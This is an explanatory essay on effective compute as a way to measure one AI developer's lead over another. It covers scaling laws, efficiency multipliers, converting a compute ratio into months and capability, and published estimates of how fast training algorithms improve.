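# Effective compute as a measure of one AI developer's lead over another

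## What is effective compute, and why use it to measure a lead?

Effective compute measures how much computation went into training an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. Two companies can use the same amount of computation and end up with models of quite different quality, because one has a better network design, cleaner data, or a less wasteful training procedure. Effective compute accounts for those advantages by counting the computation that a fixed reference method, the baseline, would have needed to produce an equally good model. Forecasters use the measure to separate progress due to bigger training runs from progress due to better methods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used it in its safety policy to decide when a new model needs thorough testing. Because the measure puts different methods into one unit, it can also express how far one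 developer is ahead of another.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running text through the network and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. They count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total is the model's training compute. *Compute Multipliers*, a practitioner's essay on training efficiency, describes it more concretely as "how many GPUs, for how long", where GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

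Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. They are equivalent because a program that can predict what comes next in a text can store the text in less space.

Pretraining loss is the score for this stage, and it measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Its perplexity is 4, meaning that it has the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Loss is thus the logarithm of perplexity,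 and lower is better. The score depends on the test text, so a developer that wants to compare its models over the years has to keep the text fixed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using a held-out dataset from its own codebase.

Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Most of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

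A capability index instead scores the finished model, combining its results on many benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding) into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

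### Scaling laws

Pretraining loss falls as training compute grows, and it falls so regularly that researchers can fit a curve to it. They call such a curve a scaling law. One common form is

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss that a well-tuned run with that much compute reaches. L_min is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. The constant a is the loss above the floor at one unit of compute, and b determines how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows.

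In an invented example, the floor is 2, a is 1, b is 0.1, and compute is counted in multiples of a starting run. The starting run reaches a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.79, a hundred times to 2.63, and a thousand times to 2.50. Each tenfold increase predictably removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor, so halving that excess takes roughly a thousandfold increase.

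Developers rely on these curves because training every design at full size would take too much compute. They train a series of small models, fit the curve, and extrapolate to choose the design and settings of the large run. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the practice, warn that research groups differ in the equation they fit, their training set-up and their optimisation method, and that each choice can change the conclusions. Earlier studies disagreed, for example, on the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Researchers are still studying why the loss follows such a curve. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that one part of the loss arises because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and that this part shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Reasoning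 about effective compute doesn't require this explanation to be right, but it does require the curve to hold over the range where someone uses it.

### From efficiency multiplier to effective compute

Suppose a new training method needs 1 unit of compute to reach the loss that the baseline reaches with 3. The new method then has an efficiency multiplier of 3. On the invented curve above, it lowers the loss at 1 unit from 3.00 to 2.90. The baseline needs a training run three times the size to get the same improvement, which looks small when expressed as a change in loss. This is a good part of the reason for using compute as the unit.

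Effective compute is training compute times the efficiency multiplier. If a new method trained with compute C reaches the same loss as the baseline trained with m × C, the multiplier is m and the effective compute is m × C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a plot of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole line to the left, so every level of capability requires less compute by the same factor. This picture is oversimplified, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If a method helps large runs more than small ones, no single multiplier describes it.

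This gain has several names. Epoch AI uses "compute efficiency gain", *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses "compute-equivalent gain", and people inside the laboratories tend to speak of compute multipliers. Both better data and better algorithms count toward the gain, since either one lowers the compute needed for a given result.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May of that year, defines effective compute as a "scaling-trend-based metric" that accounts for both the FLOP spent and the gains from better algorithms. An increase of K means that a pretrained model performs better on the relevant tasks by an amount "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science, so the multiplier depends on the mixture as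 well as on the method. The definition covers only the pretrained model. For fine-tuning and similar improvements, Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The company called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

A figure for effective compute is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. If a run uses 10^25 FLOP and its method is 3 times as efficient as a 2024 baseline and 30 times as efficient as a 2020 baseline, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the 2024 baseline and 3 × 10^26 FLOP relative to the 2020 baseline. Comparing two developers therefore requires the same baseline for both, and the lead is the ratio of their two figures.

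The forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* instead splits effective compute into hardware resources and efficiency, and counts gains from better chips as efficiency. That division may be more useful for estimating what a developer could do with a fixed budget or a limited supply of chips. The split into FLOP and multiplier is better for comparing two developers' methods, because it keeps chip improvements out of the multiplier.

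### How laboratories use multipliers

The idea began with engineers, rather than outsiders, who needed it to decide which of their own experiments had worked. Almost any design can score well with enough compute, so a high score alone proves little. *Compute Multipliers* advises holding compute fixed and comparing results. A new architecture has to beat the standard one on test loss with the same compute, and a new dataset has to beat the old one in an otherwise identical run. An improvement counts as a multiplier only if it holds at all model sizes.

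The essay also estimates what efficiency gains are worth in dollars. A method that is 20 percent more efficient is in practice slightly better than having 20 percent more GPUs, because added chips spend part of their time communicating with one another. A cluster that is 20 percent larger may run only 18 percent faster. At $25,000 a chip, a company with 4,000 GPUs owns $100 million of hardware, so a gain of just 5 percent is worth about $5 million. The company can use the gain to save money, shorten a training run or train a larger model. Even small gains are therefore worth protecting, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described his company's private multipliers as among its most valuable secrets. That secrecy makes a lead hard to measure from outside.

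### What raw training compute leaves out

Training compute alone is a simple but inadequate measure of a developer's lead, because developers train their models differently. gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 from 2020, so a ranking by FLOP would put the two level. Yet Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

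Distillation also distorts the count. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student is far better than its own training compute would suggest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that rules based on training compute typically count the student's run and leave out the teacher's. Effective compute handles this better in one respect, since it includes the student's quality as a large multiplier. But it doesn't show whether that multiplier comes from a clever method or from someone's earlier and much larger training run.

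Raw compute can also be a misleading guide to the newest models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that people tend to overestimate the figure, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Estimating these models' compute from their quality would therefore have given too high a figure, and estimating their quality from their compute would have underrated them. A commentator whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, identifies with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also argues for tracking loss rather than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

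Efficiency can favour either the smaller or the larger developer. A laboratory short of chips has reason to try risky ideas that might save a great deal of compute, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did produce methods of that kind. Larger laboratories have efficiency advantages of their own. If both sides adopt a method and benefit equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes. The effective-compute lead can differ from the ratio of the two developers' training compute only if one has methods that the other lacks.

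### Why the size of a lead matters for safety

Interest in leads comes from the argument that preventing risks takes time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and warned that commercial racing makes the risks worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

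A developer loses more by holding a model back when a rival is close. Suppose a developer finds a warning sign and needs three months to investigate it. If the nearest rival will have an equally capable model in two weeks, the developer gives up first place, possibly to a company that would not have investigated. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the same three months use up a quarter of the lead, and the developer is still in front when it resumes. The size of a developer's lead therefore limits how long it can delay on its own before a rival overtakes it.

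This reasoning has weak points. A developer may use its lead to pull further ahead instead of slowing down. The rival may speed up during the delay or acquire the leader's methods. The leader may also misjudge the size of its lead, and so pause for too long or race against a competitor who was never close. Better measurement could correct only this misjudgment.

Developers could coordinate as an alternative to the leader using up its lead. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and accepts that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Under his proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, each developer would adopt common limits and not cross them until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. If everybody kept to the limits, the leader would lose much less by waiting.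 Developers would still need a way to compare models from different companies on a single scale.

A developer can also keep its lead after the technology that produced it spreads. As training becomes cheaper, more groups can reproduce what the leaders did earlier, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Cheaper training also raises the performance that every developer can reach with its existing budget, which they call the performance effect, and the developers with the largest budgets can use it to reach new capabilities first. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs help large investors in compute maintain their leads. This is fairly good news for a developer that wants time for safety work, because others matching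 its older models does not necessarily mean that its lead has shrunk.

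## How is a lead in effective compute calculated, and what is it worth in months and in capability?

A developer deciding whether it can accept a three-month delay needs to know its lead in months. Multiplying each company's training compute by its efficiency multiplier gives its effective compute. A growth rate then converts the ratio between the two companies' effective compute into time. Estimating how much more capable the leader's models are takes a further step, for which the evidence is much weaker.

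### The lead as a ratio

With C for training compute and M for the efficiency multiplier, effective compute is E = C × M, and the lead of developer A over developer B is

lead = E_A / E_B = (C_A / C_B) × (M_A / M_B)

A lead of 1 means that the two are level, and a lead below 1 means that B is ahead.

In a hypothetical case, developer A trains with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and has a multiplier of 10, while developer B trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has a multiplier of 2. A's effective compute is 6 × 10^26 FLOP and B's is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so A leads by a factor of 1.5, although it used less than a third of B's training compute.

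Because a multiplier depends on its baseline, mixing baselines can reverse the result. Suppose A measures its multiplier of 10 against a good method from 2024, while B uses a 2022 method that needs six times as much compute as the 2024 one. B will then report a multiplier of 12 instead of 2, and the formula will show B ahead by a factor of 4 when it is actually behind. If both use the 2022 method, A's multiplier becomes 60 and B's 12, and their ratio is 5, just as it was with the 2024 method. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect the lead, provided that both developers use the same one and that their multipliers don't change with the size of the run. The ratio M_A / M_B is then how many times more compute B, using its own methods, would need to match a run by A.

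Forecasters usually work with the logarithms of these figures, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(lead) = log(C_A / C_B) + log(M_A / M_B)

In base 10 the example gives −0.52 + 0.70 = 0.18. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), A is about 0.5 behind on compute, 0.7 ahead on methods, and 0.18 ahead overall. Logarithms are also symmetric between the two developers, so a fourfold lead for A is +0.60 and a fourfold lead for B is −0.60. If a developer's effective compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, which makes it easy to convert a gap into time.

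### What errors in the multipliers do

Suppose each multiplier in the example may be off by a factor of 2 either way. A's true multiplier is then between 5 and 20, and B's is between 1 and 4. The lead is 0.3 × 5/4 = 0.375 in the worst case for A and 0.3 × 20/1 = 6 in the best case. A could therefore have six times B's effective compute, or B could have 2.7 times A's, so the estimates don't show which developer is ahead.

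Those extremes require both estimates to be wrong by the full factor and in opposite directions. If the two errors are independent, and each twofold range is a 90 percent interval on a logarithmic scale, the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a factor of about 2.7 instead of 4. The 90 percent range for the lead then runs from 0.56 to 4.0, and the probability that A is ahead is about 75 percent, which is a weak basis for a safety decision. An error that affects both multipliers equally, such as a mistake in measuring the shared baseline, cancels out. Uncertainty about either company's training compute widens the range again.

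### From a ratio to months

If a follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, after t years it has grown by g^t. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t equals the lead, so

t = ln(lead) / ln(g)

with t in years. A 4x lead is worth about 4.7 months if the growth rate is 35x a year, and about 7.6 months if it is 9x a year.

Published growth rates differ a lot. The 35x figure is Anthropic's rough estimate of the average from 2018 to 2024, from policy text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a survey by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, multiplies 3.5x annual growth in training compute by 4.5x from better methods to get about 16x a year. If compute and methods each improved threefold a year, the rate would be 9x.

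| Lead | Months at 9x a year | Months at 16x a year | Months at 35x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4x | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 10x | 12.6 | 10.0 | 7.8 |

Each doubling of the lead adds a fixed number of months, which depends on how fast effective compute grows. It adds 3.8 months at 9x a year, 3.0 at 16x and 2.3 at 35x. In the invented example, A's 1.5x lead equals about two months. But at 16x a year, the full error range of 0.375x to 6x means A could be anywhere from four months behind to nearly eight months ahead.

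Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its capability index for roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. At a growth rate of 16x a year, a three-month lead corresponds to a ratio of 2 in effective compute, so a twofold error in a single multiplier is enough to hide it.

However, a company can lead for longer than any one of its models does, because it often replaces its own best model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 replaced it in December, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 at the end of March 2025. OpenAI thus led for more than six months, although neither of its models led for as long as four months.

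### Whose growth rate to use

Converting a lead into months normally uses the follower's growth rate, because a developer that pauses needs to know how quickly its rival will catch up. The leader's past growth rate shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader has been growing at 35x a year and the follower grows at 9x, a 4x lead means that the leader passed the follower's present level 4.7 months ago, but the follower will need 7.6 months to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic's 35x figure describes the most capable model in the world at each point, whoever made it, so it isn't really either company's rate.

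If the leader doesn't stop, the gap closes only when the follower grows faster, and the time until it draws level is

t = ln(lead) / (ln g_B − ln g_A)

where g_A is the leader's growth and g_B the follower's. With a 4x lead, a leader growing at 9x and a follower at 35x, this comes to about a year. With equal growth rates the follower never catches up. A six-month lead is therefore a statement about how long the leader could stand still, and it doesn't predict that the rival will overtake it in six months.

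Growth rates can also change abruptly. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. If a follower's loss on the same text is 0.02 higher than the leader's, the follower needs eleven months to close the gap at the older rate and less than seven weeks at the newer one. Using the wrong rate could therefore make the estimated time wrong by a factor of seven, even if the gap were measured perfectly.

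Developers also speed up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (short posts begun in 2024), broke the capability index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and for a while OpenAI's trend was practically the industry's trend. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later. If so, a forecaster who had extrapolated Anthropic's rate from early 2025 would have overestimated how long OpenAI's lead would last. A follower that hasn't yet adopted a method the leader already uses may be about to speed up.

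A forecaster who expects such a change can apply the formula in stages. A follower that is 4x behind and grows at 9x a year for three months gains a factor of 1.7. If it then speeds up to 35x a year, it covers the remaining factor of 2.3 in just under three months, for a total of just under six months.

A forecaster can also look at what drives a developer's growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows an equation from the economics of ideas, in which methods improve according to

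dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × X^λ

Here X is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder improvements become as methods get better. Dividing by M gives the growth rate of M, which is proportional to M^(−β) × X^λ. This rate stays constant only if M^β grows as fast as X^λ, so in the long run the logarithm of M grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of X. If experiments and training runs both get their compute from the same growing stock of chips, extra chips raise effective compute both directly, through larger runs, and indirectly, through better methods. If λ equals β, a developer whose compute triples every year eventually increases its effective compute 9x a year. On this account, a follower's orders for new chips are a better guide to its growth than its past models are. But the equation assumes that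 a developer makes its own discoveries, and a follower that copies a rival's methods can grow faster without running more experiments.

### The best finished model and the next one

So far the lead has meant a comparison of two models that already exist. A developer's position also depends on what it could train next, with the chips and methods it has now. Its training compute for such a run is

C_next = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

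For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 90 days, deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying this by the developer's current efficiency multiplier gives the effective compute its next model could have. This is an upper limit, since a developer that puts all its chips into one run has none left for experiments or serving customers.

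The two measures can put different companies ahead. Suppose B in the invented example discovers methods as good as A's, and neither company has bought more chips. B's best finished model still has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26, so A still leads by 1.5 times. But B's next run will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 10, for an effective compute of 2 × 10^27. A's next run will reach 6 × 10^26 again, so B will be ahead by 3.3 times. If A pauses for three months because its models have a comfortable lead, it may lose that lead during the pause.

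Even a new model is somewhat behind its developer's methods, because it doesn't include discoveries made after its training run began. Redwood Research expects this to push developers toward shorter runs, since a long run misses more improvements when methods improve quickly. If methods improve 4.5x a year, a model that has just finished three months of training is already about 1.5 times less efficient than one its developer could start training that day, a gap that happens to be as large as A's entire lead.

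Outsiders can also miss the gap between a developer's best finished model and its best released one. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A rival that compared its own newest internal model with Fable 5.2 would have overestimated its position relative to Anthropic.

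### Hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute itself depends on money and on chips. Separating them gives

E = spending × FLOP per dollar × M

The middle term is hardware efficiency, and M is algorithmic efficiency. Redwood Research estimates that spending grows about 2.6x a year and FLOP per dollar about 1.35x, which together make training compute grow 3.5x a year. It estimates that better methods contribute another 4.5x. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for a little over half of the growth in effective compute, spending for about a third, and better chips for about a tenth.

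Splitting effective compute into its factors shows what kind of advantage one developer has over another. If two companies have equal budgets and equally good methods but one pays less for computation, that company will have more effective compute, and the other can close the gap by buying better chips. Closing a gap in methods requires research or learning what the leader knows.

A developer can count some improvements as either extra FLOP or an algorithmic gain, but not both. For example, training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones lets the same chip do more operations per second, though less precisely. If A doubled its speed this way, reported twice the FLOP, and also doubled its algorithmic multiplier, its calculated effective compute would be twice the correct figure.

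Counting operations can also understate the gain from new hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. The difference presumably comes from things an operation count leaves out, such as faster memory. These figures are for running models, and the gain in training may be different. Still, they suggest that two clusters with the same nominal FLOP can differ in useful output, so anyone who compares developers by FLOP alone will mistake part of a hardware advantage for better methods.

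### How much capability a tenfold increase buys

A lead in months measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, but not how much better the leader's models are in the meantime. Redwood Research's 2025 post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to measure that difference in standard deviations, a unit borrowed from human testing. In a profession of two million people, the median member is at zero, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above is about the best in the field.

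The post's best guess is that a tenfold increase in effective compute from better methods improves an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations and also makes it possible to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. It gives the figure "huge error bars". The guess is about AI systems that already match the best human researchers, so applying it to current models is an extrapolation.

The most direct evidence comes from exams with known human score distributions. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT (the US law school admission test), 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the mathematical and verbal parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. OpenAI's successive reasoning models,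 o1-preview, o1 and o3, were also about one standard deviation apart on competitive programming and on a mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the gap in compute between o1-preview and o1 is a guess, and both tests are in subjects where reinforcement learning works especially well.

Other comparisons give larger numbers. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, went from the level of roughly the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best with a little under three times as much training. Redwood Research counts this as about 1.9 standard deviations, or roughly 4 per tenfold increase in training. But all of that progress happened within one training run, and a model's strength can rise misleadingly fast toward the end of a run.

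A comparison with human brains suggests that a tenfold increase in compute is worth as much as 6 standard deviations of IQ. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12 percent of volume and goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, and 20 × 0.3 = 6. The estimate drops to 3 if a tenfold increase in compute makes a model only about three times bigger, as it does when developers also scale up the data. The comparison also treats correlation as causation, although genes and aging may affect both brain size and IQ. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* arrives at about 3 by a different argument. It fits nearly the whole human range, from three standard deviations below average to three above, into about two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

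| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Worth of a 4x lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | 0.6 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 | about 1 | 0.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Spread of human IQ | about 3 | 1.8 |

The last column multiplies by 0.6, the base-10 logarithm of 4. The language-model evidence deserves the most weight because it comes from the systems in question. It implies that a 4x lead is worth about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which would move a model from the 50th percentile of professionals to the 73rd. This difference is noticeable but not overwhelming, and the error range on the lead itself is much wider than 4x.

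A lead can also be converted into points on a capability index. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If effective compute grows 16x a year, a 4x lead is worth six months, or about 7 points at the faster rate. That is roughly a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

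Researchers also convert in the other direction, from benchmark scores to compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. But a benchmark of essay writing or general knowledge could give quite a different multiplier, and so a different lead.

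### Why equal ratios need not be equal steps

Increasing effective compute from 10 to 100 units doesn't necessarily bring the same improvement as increasing it from 1 to 10, though both are tenfold increases. On the invented loss curve in the previous section, the first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.21, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.13. These figures don't show whether the third increase is less useful to a user than the first.

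Benchmarks distort the steps in another way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds an index from mathematics questions using a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a equal to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty answers correctly half the time. Three further units of ability raise this to 73, 88 and then 95 percent, so equal steps in ability add less and less to the score. The index undoes this compression by working with θ, but its steps are equal only because the method assumes the particular curve σ.

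The choice of benchmark also affects how large a step looks. The same report compares four measures of capability over time. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of them, but no faster on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a leader might be far ahead in coding and barely ahead in work that is hard to grade.

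A lead in loss can overstate or understate a lead in capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release. Two developers could thus have the same effective compute in pretraining while one is well ahead in capability, mainly because of better post-training. Ivanov doubts that the exact rate applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

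OpenAI's data show the opposite mismatch. Its loss broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, but two capability indices, one of them Epoch AI's, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better predictor of text doesn't automatically gain as much from a long chain of reasoning. METR says it reviewed the note proposing this less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a large lead in loss may give only a modest lead on hard tasks, at least until the leader learns to make better use of longer answers.

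One task-based measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats time horizon as a smooth function of effective compute, and the horizon's growth rate turns out to be proportional to the growth rate of compute. Multiplying effective compute by a given factor therefore always multiplies time horizon by the same amount. For instance, if the horizon quadrupled while effective compute grew sixteenfold, a 4x lead in effective compute would let the leader's models handle tasks twice as long.

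*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes a model for forecasting when AI will reach various milestones, in which each doubling of the horizon can be easier or harder than the one before. It argues that doublings are more likely to get easier, because AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length. The horizon must therefore become infinite at some point, which cannot happen under steady exponential growth. If doublings do get easier, the same 4x lead would be worth more capability each year, and a developer that judged its lead by what a similar ratio was worth in the past would underestimate it.

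## How fast have training algorithms improved, according to published estimates?

Converting a lead in effective compute into months requires knowing how fast effective compute grows, and much of the uncertainty in that rate is about how quickly methods improve. Researchers express this improvement as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Their central estimates run from about 1.7x to about 60x. The lowest come from image recognition in the 2010s, and the highest from language models released between 2023 and 2025. If training compute grows 3.5x a year, a 4x lead equals seven months when methods improve 3x a year, and just under four months when they improve 20x.

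### Early estimates from image recognition

In 2020 OpenAI published an analysis by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 began the deep learning boom. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown recorded how much compute later networks needed to reach the same accuracy, mostly using open-source re-implementations. AlexNet had needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs a trillion operations a second for 3.1 days. GoogLeNet needed 0.71 in 2014, ShuffleNet 0.15 in 2017 and EfficientNet 0.069 in 2019. EfficientNet therefore needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

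Progress on other tasks looked faster, though over shorter periods. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, or close to 4x a year. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with 8 times less compute. Each figure rests on a single pair of systems, and Hernandez and Brown cautioned that they had too few data points to know whether the trends held elsewhere.

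They also pointed out that their method measures progress only from the point when somebody first reaches a capability. By then, better algorithms may already have reduced the compute needed from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one, and the 44x figure leaves out that gain.

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted an equation to the published results of about a hundred computer vision models, rather than retraining a few networks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives their result as a doubling of efficiency every nine months (95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months), or 2.5x a year.

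### The 2024 estimate for language models

Much later work starts from the 3x a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They extended the statistical approach to text, beginning with a scaling law that has separate terms for model size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the minimum loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

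The next step is to assume that better methods act like a bigger model and more data. A model from year Y then behaves like one from a reference year Y0 with these larger quantities:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y0))

The constants g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective model size and effective data. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D makes the predicted loss fall from year to year even if nobody trains a larger model. Since training compute C is about 6 × N × D, the same substitution gives

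effective compute = C × exp((g_N + g_D) × (Y − Y0))

The exponential is the efficiency multiplier relative to typical methods in year Y0. It doubles every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. For example, if effective data doubled every 12 months and effective model size every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

To fit the constants, the researchers gathered test results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, a much older collection of mostly newspaper text. Only 231 of the models had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training set size required for the equation. The researchers then tried about 90 versions of the equation, checking how well each predicted the results of models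 left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but a single rate of progress for all of them, and it accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out results.

In this version, efficiency doubles every 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the different versions gives a median of 7.5 months and a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The paper's headline estimate is that required compute halves about every eight months, which people usually round to 3x a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a web summary of the study, gives a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. The pooled interval is safer to use because it includes the uncertainty about which equation is right. It corresponds to improvement of 1.4x to over 100x a year, although the researchers doubted the fast end.

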